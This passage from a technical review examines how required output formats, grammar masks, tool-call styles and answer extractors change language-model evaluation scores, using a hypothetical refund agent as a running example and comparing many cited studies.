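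Nguyen and colleagues seem to report the opposite result. In their experiments with open-weight models, adding a mask without changing the prompt maintained or improved accuracy. The improvement was sometimes very large, as the GSM8K results below show (in percent, for six of the nine models). In the first four columns of figures, the model had to reason inside a JSON field. In the last, it reasoned freely and then wrote its answer as masked JSON. The third column is the second divided by the first.

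| Model | Valid outputs, no mask | Accuracy, no mask | Accuracy among valid outputs, no mask | Accuracy with mask | Accuracy with free reasoning, then masked JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.2 | 0 | – | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5 | 17.6 | 61.8 | 63.4 | 75.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.7 | 42.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6 | 56.7 | 90.6 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.2 | 91.2 | 92.9 | 91.9 | 93.9 |
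| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4 | 76.7 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

For these scores, Nguyen and colleagues counted even a correct JSON object as wrong if the model had wrapped it in a code fence, which helps explain how Gemma 2 could score zero. With the mask, each model was right about as often as it had been in its valid outputs without the mask. The mask therefore removed format failures but left the quality of the reasoning roughly unchanged.

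On this reading, the two studies agree. If right answers had been equally common among valid and malformed outputs in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, their strict score would have risen from about 32% to about 51% with the mask, while their lenient score fell slightly. One paper could have reported a large benefit and the other a small loss from the same outputs.

The last column shows how many points a model still loses to the format when the final answer is masked in both conditions. The loss ranges from nothing for Gemma 2 to 12 points for Qwen3-1.7B. It could be far larger on Last Letter, where Llama 3 scored 2% when it reasoned inside masked JSON and 71% when it reasoned freely first. Kurt had reached 77% with masked JSON on the same task, using a Llama 3 model of the same size. His prompt included a worked example in JSON, which the prompt used by Nguyen and colleagues lacked,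 so a result for one prompt is a poor guide to what a model can do in that format.

Some of the benefit that Nguyen and colleagues report comes from a rule about the answer's length, not from the format. When Llama 3 reasoned freely on Last Letter, it scored 53.6% both without a mask and with a mask that enforced only the JSON structure. The score rose 17.4 points to 71% when the schema also required exactly four letters, the largest gain they attribute to such a rule.

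### Large schemas and token limits

Asking for JSON usually makes the prompt longer and more demanding, which could itself lower accuracy. To separate this effect from that of the format, Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, wrote a detailed prose prompt that asked for the same analysis as a large JSON schema but let the model answer in any format. The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 hard competition problems.

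| Model | Short prompt, free text | Detailed prompt, free text | JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

For the two weaker models, the longer prompt accounts for 8 or 9 points of the loss, and JSON accounts for another 28 points in one model and 19 in the other. The Haiku result conflicts with Lee and colleagues' finding that the same model scored about one point higher on MATH-500 when the prompt asked for JSON.

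The schema and the token limit explain most of the conflict between Lee and colleagues' results and Fan's. Lee and colleagues used simple schemas, while Fan's had a 1,774-character description and required the known values, the approach and a verification of every step. Haiku scored 90.3% with a light schema that had one reasoning field. With the large schema, 49% of Haiku's responses were cut off at the 2,048-token limit. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, truncation fell to 2% and accuracy rose from 52.5% to 84%.

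Fan nonetheless reports that no output failed to parse and attributes all the losses to reasoning errors. But when the extractor couldn't parse the JSON, it took the last number in the text, so a response cut off in the middle of a calculation still yielded an "answer". Of the 49 truncated responses, 45 counted as wrong. Many of Haiku's apparent judgment failures were therefore token-limit failures. An extraction failure rate of zero may only mean that the extractor has a fallback for output it can't parse.

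GPT-4o mini, by contrast, never reached the limit, and raising the limit only increased its accuracy from 34% to 36%, so for this model the large schema did lower the quality of the answers. Fan proposes that keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks takes up some of the limited capacity the model needs for the mathematics. The experiment can't confirm this, because the larger and smaller schemas differed in prompt length, number of fields and depth of nesting all at once.

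The claim that stronger models have capacity to spare is also less secure than the table suggests. When Fan repeated the large-schema test on Sonnet 4.6, accuracy was 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to a change on the provider's servers. But accuracy in the other conditions stayed stable, so from an evaluator's point of view the drop is still an effect of the format.

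A schema with no room for reasoning lowered scores more than any amount of detail did. GPT-4o scored 56.3% in free text, 17% when the schema contained only an answer field, and 58.7% when a reasoning field was added. When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to reply with a tool call, the model wrote only the call's arguments, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. The theorem in *CRANE* describes this situation, and an agent's scaffold can easily create it because agents deliver their decisions through tool calls.

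### Findings of no effect, and effects of training

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, argue that simple accuracy comparisons can mislead. On eight reasoning tasks, such comparisons showed positive, negative and neutral effects of structured output on GPT-4o. They then asked whether quality in each of 48 scenarios was best described as depending on the wording of the instructions, the output format, both or neither. They found no causal effect of the format in 43 scenarios. Three of the other five also involved the instructions.

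This is good evidence that instructions often get mixed up with formats. It is weaker evidence that formats are harmless, because a method can miss a small effect, and the result covers only one model and one set of tasks. Fan's results for GPT-4o show how both findings can hold. On the easy GSM8K problems, it scored 90% in free text and 92% in JSON. On the hard competition problems with the large schema, it fell from 56.2% to 44%.

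The effect may also depend on how the model was trained. A base model has learned only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared free text with masked JSON on eleven models of both kinds, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They conclude that constraints often improve the performance of base models and often worsen that of instruction-tuned models.

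Their figures support the second half better than the first. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, all six instruction-tuned models did worse in JSON, by 2 to 11 points. Only two of the five base models did better, Llama 3 (from 42.5% to 59.6%) and Mistral (from 64.7% to 71.5%), while OLMo fell from 72% to 38%. On the strict measure of IFEval, a test of following instructions, again only two of the five base models did better.

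It is also unclear how much of the drop in scores reflects worse reasoning. On SQuAD, an output counted as correct if it contained the right phrase anywhere, which favors free text because a wordy answer is more likely to include the phrase than a short JSON value. IFEval checks instructions such as avoiding certain punctuation, which can conflict with a requirement to write JSON. That conflict may explain why Llama 3.1 falls from 84.1% to 52.6% on IFEval.

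Schall and de Melo also tested a condition that Lee and colleagues left out, in which a mask enforces JSON but the prompt still asks for free text. Base Mistral scored 4.6% in this condition, down from 71.5% with a suitable prompt. The instruction-tuned version fell only from 73.7% to 70.9%, and Phi-3 did better without the suitable prompt. A mismatch between prompt and schema can therefore sharply lower one model's score and barely affect another's, even though every output is valid. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) examines the tradeoff between validity and correctness in small models.

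### Tasks where a format helps

The losses are largest on tasks that need several steps of reasoning. A format can help when the task is to choose from a list, because it can rule out answers that aren't on the list. Tam and colleagues found that JSON mode greatly improved Gemini 1.5 Flash's performance on a medical task with 49 possible diagnoses. On their other classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive with free text and sometimes better. They suggest that JSON mode reduces errors in selecting an answer, while free text may introduce distractions and make the answer harder to extract.

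However, requiring a format can sometimes lower multiple-choice scores. Schall and de Melo describe classification as stable under constraints, with Phi-3 as the one exception on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In their table, Phi-3 drops from 67.4% to 55.4%, but the instruction-tuned Llama 3 also drops, from 54.4% to 41%. They compared the probabilities of the answer options after a fixed opening such as `{"answer": "`, so the models could not reason before answering in either condition.

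Some models solve logic puzzles better in a structured format. Lee and colleagues found that asking for JSON raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on ZebraLogic by 13.5 points and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 4. They read 100 cases per model in which only the structured answer was right. In most of them, the free-text answer was wrong because of a reasoning error, not a misprinted letter. The JSON format seems to have led these models to work through the clues more reliably. Neither model showed a comparable gain in mathematics or science.

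Other gains in the same study were due more to a weak free-text baseline than to the format. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model also did better on ZebraLogic in structured formats, but 16% of its free-text responses were guesses with no reasoning, which a required reasoning field prevented. When the researchers excluded those guesses, three of the four gains disappeared. SmolLM3 gained on GPQA because it had scored below chance in free text. If a format improves a score, the evaluator should check whether the free-text prompt elicited the model's ability.

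The words a schema allows can change decisions as well. Nguyen and colleagues asked four Qwen models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left accuracy almost unchanged. They then kept the prompt but allowed only alternatives such as "Good", "Enjoyable", "Bad" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points, although the models still had to choose between the same two opinions and needed only one word to answer. An agent that has read a policy about "approving" refunds might make similar errors if its schema allows only "accept" and "reject".

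Formats also affect choices that have no right answer. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for things like the name of a tree, in prose and in a serialization format such as JSON. Answers in the structured format were more conventional, with average surprisal (a measure of how unusual an answer is) falling from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, and all six moved toward the most common answer. This matters for evaluations of an agent's preferences or the variety of its plans, though it doesn't measure accuracy.

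### Newer and stronger models

Three of the four closed models that Lee and colleagues tested scored no lower on average when the prompt asked for a format without enforcing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. The researchers couldn't determine whether the newer models avoided a loss because of training on structured output, other training or scale, and they consider four models too few for a general conclusion.

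Enforcing some formats made one of the three models, GPT-5.4 nano, much less accurate in mathematics. Its accuracy fell by 59 points when a mask required XML and by 29 when it required LaTeX. It wrote placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" where the answer belonged. With enforced JSON it did slightly better than in free text. Lee and colleagues think its training for structured output covered JSON and did not carry over to other grammars. A newer model can also be worse at a format than its predecessor. With the same XML prompt and mask, the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano scored 29.5%.

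The most capable model in any of these studies is Claude Opus 4.7. Fan gave it 133 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, and its accuracy was 96.2% in free text and 91% in JSON. It got 10 problems right only in free text and 3 right only in JSON, which is the weak evidence described at the start of this section. Neither this difference nor the 4-point loss on GPQA was significant. Pooling the two sets gives a significant result (p = 0.024), but Fan chose to pool them after seeing the data, and the result is no longer significant when a third set of 500 very hard problems is added. A loss of about five points is plausible for a model this capable, but it is not established.

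A required format may hurt a model less if the model reasons at length before it begins its visible answer. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3, which reasons this way, was more resilient to output formats than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Fan's test, Opus 4.7 scored 94.7% in JSON with extended thinking and 91% without it.

None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Fan's experiments with Opus 4.7 did not include grammar enforcement, so we have no measurement, for models at that level or above, of how enforcing a format with a grammar changes the results compared with only requesting it. The studies also did not measure the loss in performance from requiring a format over a long agent run, in which the model writes many structured calls and each one depends on the results of the last.

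## Choosing how the agent should give its answer

An evaluator can often reduce the accuracy loss from a required format by letting the agent reason before the format applies. The table lists six ways to collect an answer, starting with the one that interferes least with the model's writing.

| Method | Steps | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free text, extracted later** | The model answers freely, and an extractor finds the answer | One call plus the extraction | The extractor misses or misreads the answer |
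| **Free text, then a formatting call** | The model answers freely, and a second call rewrites the answer to fit the schema | Two calls, about double the tokens | The second call changes the answer |
| **Hidden reasoning, then structured output** | The model reasons in a separate text, then writes the structured output | One call, often with many more tokens | The reasoning uses up the token limit |
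| **Trigger** | The model writes freely until it produces a chosen token, such as `{`, and a mask then enforces the schema | One call, 10 to 20 extra tokens | The token appears too early |
| **Schema with a reasoning field first** | The model writes its reasoning and then its answer as fields of one object | One call, plus field names and brackets | The model reasons less than it would in free text |
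| **Bare answer schema** | The model writes only the answer | One call, fewest tokens | The model can't reason in writing |

### Separating reasoning from formatting

Lee and colleagues tested two remedies on their six open-weight models. In the first, the model answered in free text without being told about a format, and a second call converted the answer to the required format. Compared with writing the structured answer in one call, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. The average gain was 6.8 points.

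The other remedy was hidden reasoning, which improved 43 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. Eight of the 11 losses were on the logic puzzles and none were in mathematics. Some of the gain is unrelated to format, because hidden reasoning can also improve free-text answers. Compared with free text that also follows hidden reasoning, which is a fairer baseline, structured output ranged from 3 points worse to 8 points better, depending on the model and task.

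Adding schema descriptions and worked examples to the prompt helped much less, leaving most of the loss in place. Putting the reasoning field before the answer doesn't remove the loss either, since the schemas in this study already did that.

A second call made to format the answer can also change it. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the second call included the task description, and Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher on the science questions after formatting than in free text. Either the second call corrected some answers, or the extractor had failed to find some correct answers in the free text.

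*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in the other direction. In its method, draft-conditioned decoding, the model writes a free draft, then writes the final answer under a mask with the draft in its prompt. The draft reduces the distortion from masking because it makes the required tokens, such as `{`, more likely. In the paper's example, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81. With only a mask it answered 27, the value of 2x − 1, but with a draft it correctly answered 14.

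On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-14B scored 47.6% with only a mask and 58.6% with a draft first. The drafts scored 76%, so the formatting step still lost 17 points. For the four models with a detailed breakdown, only 73% to 84% of correct drafts led to a correct final answer, as did at most 3.3% of wrong drafts. An evaluator who saw only the final JSON would record the lost answers as judgment failures, so it is worth saving the draft and comparing its answer with the final one. Drafting added little time, taking the whole test from 1.57 to 1.78 minutes for the 7-billion-parameter model.

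Reddy and colleagues disagree with Lee and colleagues about the cause of the loss. In their mathematics test, the format request alone lowered scores by at most about 5 points, and the mask lowered them by another 9 to 28. They also found that hidden reasoning did not prevent the loss in a small reasoning model, which scored 63.2% in free text and 51.2% when a mask applied only to the answer. Using a second model for the formatting raised the score to 62.6%. The two studies used different models and schemas, so an evaluator can't assume that either result will hold for another model. A small trial with and without the mask would show how it affects the model in question.

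### Applying the format later or separately

The trigger method needs only one call. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let each model reason freely until it wrote a trigger token. A mask then enforced a schema with a single field, `final_answer`. In one example, the question asked for a letter, but the model's free text ended with the name "Helga". After the trigger, the model wrote the correct letter, A.

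The largest gain, 27 points for Gemma 2 on a medical diagnosis task, is misleading because the comparison method used another model to extract answers from free text, and that extractor often missed the answer on this task. On school mathematics, the gains were about 3 points for Llama 3 and less than 1 for Gemma 2.

The method fails when the trigger appears too early. Small models sometimes wrote `{` in the middle of a calculation, and the mask then made them answer before they had finished. Because the output is valid, the failure looks like poor reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the token that ends the response as the only trigger. This lets the model finish its reasoning, but can waste tokens if the model answers first and explains afterwards. A token limit on the unconstrained part prevents endless loops.

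Triggers also don't help if the structured output has to start with the first token, because the method then becomes ordinary masking, as Reddy and colleagues point out. For triggers to help an agent, the scaffold has to let the model write text before each tool call.

*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (Deng, Kung and Peng, 2025) instead prompts the model with only the task and leaves the format to a small helper model. The helper estimates the factor c from grammar-aligned decoding, and the program uses this estimate to adjust the model's probabilities.

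With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.2% on school mathematics, compared with 82.3% when the prompt asked for the format and 81.3% when a mask enforced it. Some of the gain may come from fixing format failures, since 3.7% of the prompted outputs broke the format. The required format was only the phrase "The final answer is", so the result may not carry over to JSON tool calls. Each token took 1.67 times as long to generate as in free text, but the masking software in the same test was slower. The main drawback for evaluators is that each new model needs its own helper, which Deng and colleagues trained on more than a million of the model's outputs.

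### What the schema lets the agent say

Schema design can change the task. Besides putting a `reasoning` field before `decision`, the evaluator in the kettle example could add a `days_since_delivery` field, which would remind the agent to check the date. That may be good design for a shop, but it makes the test easier, and an agent that passes might not have checked the date without the reminder.

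The permitted values can also exclude the right answer. If `amount` has to be a whole number and the kettle cost 39.95 dollars, the agent can't write the correct refund. Even a type that fits every correct answer may lower accuracy. When Reddy and colleagues changed the answer field from text to an integer for school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B under a mask fell from 49.4% to 45.9%. They report that the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 81.6% to 63%, but their main results give its starting score as 73.2%, so the real loss may be closer to 10 points. Before running an evaluation, the evaluator should write out the correct output for every task and check it against the schema.

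If the schema is deeply nested, the agent can also write the right value in the wrong place. *Right Values, Wrong Places* (2026) tested this by having models arrange records in nested JSON. In tasks based on protein data, a Ministral model kept nearly all the values but put most records outside the required structure, because it had labeled atoms by serial number instead of name. The Qwen and Gemma models solved every task once the input records were ordered. If nesting isn't part of the skill being tested, a flatter schema avoids the problem.

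The most serious thing a schema can omit is an option to refuse, abstain or ask. Suppose the kettle's delivery date is missing from the order record. The agent should ask for it, but the schema allows only "approve" and "deny", so every valid output is a wrong decision. A mask makes this worse by preventing the agent from asking in prose. The schema causes the resulting errors, but they look like judgment failures.

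There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest is *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared ordering agents given a format request in the prompt with ordering agents given a JSON schema. With the schema, the rate of unsafe acceptance of orders fell from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 41.7% for Gemma 2 2B. The share of outputs with the right meaning changed little. However, the experiment did not compare schemas with and without an option to abstain.

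An evaluator can add values such as "ask_customer" and "escalate" to the `decision` field. This changes the test, because an uncertain agent can now avoid deciding. The task set should include cases where asking is right and cases where it is wrong, and the evaluator should write scoring rules for both before the first run.

### Tool calls as JSON, text or code

An agent's final answer can be free text, but its tool calls must be in a form that a program can execute. Most model providers offer native tool calling, in which the evaluator sends the tool schemas through the API and the model returns calls in a format it learned in training. Evaluators can instead describe the tools in the prompt and read the calls from the model's text. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, so evaluators need separate evidence to choose between these two methods.

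Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, had models write "YES" or "NO" next to the name of each available tool. Across ten models, this raised the accuracy of tool choice from 69.1% with native tool calls to 87.5%. But the text prompt also told the models to think before choosing, so the gain may come from the reasoning. The tools also took no arguments, and a yes-or-no list can't specify arguments such as the amount of a 40-dollar refund.

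*The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools* (Somma, Plante and Premji, 2026) replicated the study with 14 models and also found that text did better, by 62.3% to 47.4%, but the results for some models differed from the original. Kimi K2 did 0.6 points worse with text in the replication, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found a gain of more than 50 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 12 points with text in the original study and lost 34 in the replication, although its replication data were incomplete.

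The replication's scores also mix format and judgment. Somma and colleagues set a condition's accuracy to zero if at least 70 of its 80 trials ended in an error. Mistral 7B, which has no native tool calling, scored zero because all 320 of its structured trials ended in errors. That score doesn't measure which tools it would have chosen. Without this rule, average accuracy with native calls was 51.9%, so the rule accounts for about 4 points of the reported 15-point gap.

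Plain text can also interfere more than the native format for some models. In *MCPVerse* (2025), a benchmark of tool use, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.3% with native calls and 35.6% when the prompt described the tools and the call format. It often invented tool results instead of waiting for real ones. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the prompt's call format and the one used in training. The scores of DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o differed by less than 5 points between the two methods.

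Agents can also write their tool calls as code. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen et al., 2026) compared JSON calls with short Python scripts on 309 tasks. Eleven of the 14 models did as well or better with scripts, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% to 82.8%. The other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini, scored 20 to 27 points lower with scripts. They wrote the characters `\n` where the script needed actual line breaks, so Python rejected every multi-line script. The scoring program gave those tasks zero, although the tools and arguments in the scripts may have been right.

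When a task needed many calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 began to drop calls at around 70 in JSON, but with a script it made all 100. An evaluator who used only JSON could conclude that the model had lost track of the task. Scripts also did better on long chains of calls, but that result is harder to interpret because the test's tools returned only the arguments they were given, so the model had to work out the intermediate results itself. A script that calls a real payment system would have to use the system's replies.

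### Edit formats in coding agents

Coding agents face a similar choice when they change a file. They can rewrite the whole file, which is simple but uses many tokens, or write only the changes. A standard "unified diff" uses line numbers to show where each change belongs. Other formats quote some of the existing code to identify the place.

*To Diff or Not to Diff* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each format and tested it on five sets of code-editing tasks. The model solved 57.1% of tasks by rewriting the full code, 57.3% by rewriting whole functions, 54.4% with changes that quoted the surrounding code, and 33.2% with unified diffs. Adding line numbers to the input raised the unified-diff score only to 37.7%. Larger models may handle line numbers better, so these gaps may not apply to current frontier models.

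The format also affects how easily an evaluator can diagnose a failure. The program that Cheng and colleagues used to apply unified diffs relied only on line numbers. A correct change with a wrong line number would end up in the wrong place, and the software tests would fail as they would for a bad change. If the format instead has the agent quote the code it wants to replace, an edit fails immediately when the quote doesn't match exactly one place in the file, and the evaluator can see that the problem was the location.

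*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found that many had independently settled on the same edit format, in which the model quotes the exact text to be replaced. Some scaffolds choose the format according to the model, so two models in the same scaffold may take different tests. The evaluator should record which format each one used. The survey also describes an agent whose edit tool, when used with Anthropic's API, always reports success, even when the edit has failed, so the model gets no signal to try again.

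### Matching the method to the claim

The right choice depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. To support a claim about a deployed system, the evaluation should use that system's schema, decoding method, token limits and retry rules. For the shop, this means testing the actual `decide_refund` tool, even if the model would do better in free text. If the deployed schema gives the agent no way to ask for a missing delivery date, the test should keep that fault because it will affect customers too.

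If the claim is about what a model can do, the evaluator should use the answer method that interferes least with the model's reasoning. For a question with a single answer, that usually means free text, or free text followed by a formatting call. An agent should be allowed to reason before each call and use the call format that suits it best. To find that format, the evaluator can run a small set of tasks in each one (native calls, text and code) and read the failures. The tasks used to choose the format should not count toward the final score, because picking the best of several results would inflate it.

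## Recovering the answer from malformed output

Unless a mask enforces the schema, an evaluation will usually include some outputs that the scaffold's parser can't read. An extractor can recover many of the decisions in these outputs, and the lenient score depends on how well it does so. But it can also credit an agent with a decision the agent never made.

### Three kinds of extractor

Suppose the agent in the kettle example makes the right decision but writes its call like this:

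```
decide_refund: {"order_id": "A17", "decision": "approve", "amount": 40}
```

The scaffold expects a JSON object with the fields `name` and `arguments`. A strict parser accepts only that form, so it rejects the malformed call, as the shop's own software would.

A tolerant parser tries several known forms in a fixed order. It would find no `name` field, try other forms until it matched a tool name followed by a colon and a JSON object, and return the call with its three arguments unchanged. Zhou and colleagues use such a parser in AgentRobustBench and included this form because a Qwen3.5 model wrote calls that way. The parser also accepts calls in XML-style tags, calls written as Python code, and JSON objects that use another word for `name`, such as `function` or `tool`. Fixed rules then compare the tool name and arguments with the reference answer. Most of these rules are strict, so an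 agent can pass with a malformed call but usually not with the wrong tool or arguments.

A tolerant parser can read only the formats its developers expected. If the agent had written "I'm approving the full 40 dollars for order A17", the parser would return an empty list. Zhou and colleagues count an empty list as an omitted call, so an agent that stated its decision in prose could look like one that gave up. They also describe classifying errors from the raw outputs, which may catch some of these cases.

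The third kind of extractor is a language model instructed to find the answer. It could read both the misformatted call and the prose sentence, but it costs more to run and its errors are harder to predict. Tam and colleagues used one so that parsing errors would not distort their comparison of formats. In a check of 300 responses, GPT-4 Turbo extracted the same answer as human readers 97.7% of the time. To save money, they used Claude 3 Haiku to produce the published scores. Its agreement with GPT-4 Turbo was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They report no direct comparison between Haiku and human readers.

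A good result on one set of tasks may not hold for another. *xFinder* (2024), which trained small models specifically for extraction, reports extraction accuracies of only 66% to 80% for GPT-4.

### Strict and tolerant readings of the same outputs

Evaluators can apply several extractors to the same outputs with the lm-evaluation-harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. Its guide, EleutherAI's *Scoring & Metrics*, gives an example with a "strict-match" and a "flexible-match" filter, each with its own score. AWS lists a strict and a flexible score for the harness's version of GSM8K.

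XTuner, a library for training language models, includes simple versions of both rules for GSM8K. The strict rule requires the number to follow four hash signs, while the flexible rule takes the last number it finds. The flexible rule would misread "I approve a refund of 40 dollars because the kettle arrived 12 days ago" as 12, which would make a format failure look like a judgment failure.

The MedVision benchmark tests how well models measure and locate things in medical images. Its published scores count an answer only if it appears between two specified tags. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, also rereads every response to produce a second report that is robust to formatting errors, as described in MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*. The table shows the share of responses from 18 models in which each method found an answer.

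| Task | Strict parser | With the language model added |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor or lesion size | 77.0% | 89.7% |
| Angle or distance | 73.8% | 90.1% |
| Detection | 93.4% | 98.4% |

The gap is largest for Llama 3.2 11B, whose figure for tumors and lesions rose from 14.5% to 97.9%. MedVision calls these figures "success", but they measure only whether an answer was readable. They show that Llama's main problem on the strict test was the tags, but they don't show how well it measures tumors.

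### How the choice of extractor changes comparisons

Models differ in how they write their answers, so an extractor may miss a larger share of right answers from some models than from others, which can change their order as well as lower their scores. Tam and colleagues scored the same GSM8K responses in two ways, with a search pattern that required a number immediately after "The final answer is" and with Claude 3 Haiku as the extractor.

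| Model | Accuracy with the search pattern | Accuracy with the language model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |

Llama 3 falls from third place to fifth, and Gemma's 15-point lead over Haiku almost disappears. The search pattern would reject even "The final answer is $460", because a dollar sign comes before the number.

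The same problem can distort a comparison between formats. Lee and colleagues first scored MATH-500 with a program that exaggerated the accuracy loss from requiring a format. They then asked GPT-5.4 nano to judge whether each response was mathematically equivalent to the reference answer. They chose this over writing a separate extractor for each format because some extractors might have been more lenient than others. The judge accepted answers that the program had rejected in 3.3% of free-text outputs, 4.4% of JSON outputs and 10.5% of Markdown outputs. If the judge was right, the program's errors added about 7 percentage points to Markdown's apparent accuracy loss relative to free text.

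The program made the opposite error, accepting an answer that the judge rejected, in about 0.1% of outputs in each format. In one case, the model mentioned the reference answer, −2, before giving 1 as its final answer. The low rate of these errors doesn't show that the judge is accurate. The judge had access to the reference answer, which may have led it to accept too many answers, and Lee and colleagues don't report its error rate.

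An extractor can also fail on well-formed outputs. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) found that the scoring program for a tax task in LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, deleted decimal points. It read a model's answer of $259,487.13 as 25,948,713 dollars and marked it wrong. Xiao and Cai corrected this and a separate error in its handling of zero answers, then rescored the same responses to 96 questions. GPT6 Luna rose from 9 accepted answers to 87, Gemma 4 31B from 8 to 88, and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 8 to 91. Luna went from first place to last, although the corrected scores are too close to establish a stable ranking.

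Corrections don't always change the ranking this much. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) had a language model recheck answers about images that the official scoring programs had marked wrong, so corrections could only raise scores. Among four models, only two neighboring pairs changed places, each on a different benchmark. But on three benchmarks the average correction was 2.4 to 9.2 points, while the smallest gaps between neighboring models were 0.3 to 1.4 points. A one-point lead on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the leading model understands images better.

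When an extractor misses answers, an evaluator can improve the parser or change the prompt so that models write answers the parser can read. *FAER* (2026) tested both remedies on 64 math problems. A better parser, applied to the same outputs, raised accuracy from 73.4% to 82.8%. Asking for the four hash signs in the prompt changed the model's answer on a quarter of the problems and shortened its responses by 23%. This seemed to raise accuracy by 3 points with the old parser and lower it by 6 with the new one, though neither change was statistically significant. An evaluator who changes the prompt and the parser together can't separate their effects. EleutherAI's *Releases* records an update to the harness that changed both, after which Orca 2 went from 0% to 42% on a set of reasoning tasks.

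### When the extractor supplies the answer

A language model used as an extractor may solve the task itself, if it can, instead of only reading the agent's output. Suppose the agent writes "The kettle arrived 12 days ago, and the policy allows 30 days" and then stops. The agent hasn't decided anything, but an extractor that knows the policy may return "approve". The lenient score then counts the extractor's decision as the agent's.

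*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) found that different extraction rules can take different answers from the same response. It proposes generating the final answer again instead of extracting it, and reports better scores and more robust handling of incomplete outputs. Regenerating the answer may be a good way to find out what a model can do. But if the agent stopped before deciding, the regenerated answer is a new decision, and the evaluator should not count it as one the agent made in the original run.

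Even a simple scoring program can supply an answer it didn't find in the output. In *ABCD* (2026), which studies bias in multiple-choice tests, the program picks an option at random when it finds no answer. With ten options, a model would get credit for about one in ten of its missing answers. This has little effect on most of the models in the study, because the program's main rules found an answer in about 98% of their outputs.

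Extraction can also fail when an output contains several possible answers. *PetriBench* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, takes the last "true" or "false" in a response that lacks the required marker. An answer ending "so the claim cannot be false" would count as "false". A language model used as the extractor can make similar errors. In *LogicSkills* (2026), a benchmark of formal logic, the extractor missed a change that the tested model made to part of its answer midway through a response.

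An extractor can also turn a wrong argument into a right one. If the agent writes `"amount": 400` in a broken call, a language model used as the extractor may return 40 because it has seen the price of 40 dollars, which would hide a judgment failure. A program that only repairs brackets can cause the reverse error. If the output reaches its token limit just after `"amount": 4`, adding the missing brackets produces a valid refund of 4 dollars, although the agent may have been about to write 40. The evaluator should check whether an output reached the limit before repairing it, and treat an unfinished value as missing.

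### Keeping the extractor from deciding

An extractor can't copy a reference answer it isn't given, and it is less likely to solve the task itself if it isn't given the question. MedVision's extractor receives neither the image nor the correct measurement. In the kettle example, the extractor should receive the agent's output and the schema, which lists the permitted decisions, but not the customer's message, the shop's policy or the reference answer. A separate program or judge can then compare the extracted decision with the reference answer. Separating the two steps also lets the evaluator tell extraction errors from comparison errors, which is difficult when one judge does both steps, as in the study by Lee and colleagues.

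The extractor should also quote the words that contain the answer. MedVision's software searches the original response for the quotation and reads the digits from it, so a number the model never wrote can't enter the results. The extractor can still choose the wrong one of two numbers, but the quotation makes that error easy for a person to check.

An extractor has to be able to return "no answer found". *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which compares models' survey answers with people's, uses a parser that accepts "My answer is strongly agree" but rejects "Agree" if the options include both "Agree a little" and "Agree strongly". *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) similarly accepts a match only if there are no others. MedVision also separates responses that state no answer from extractor failures, which make up about 0.4% of the total.

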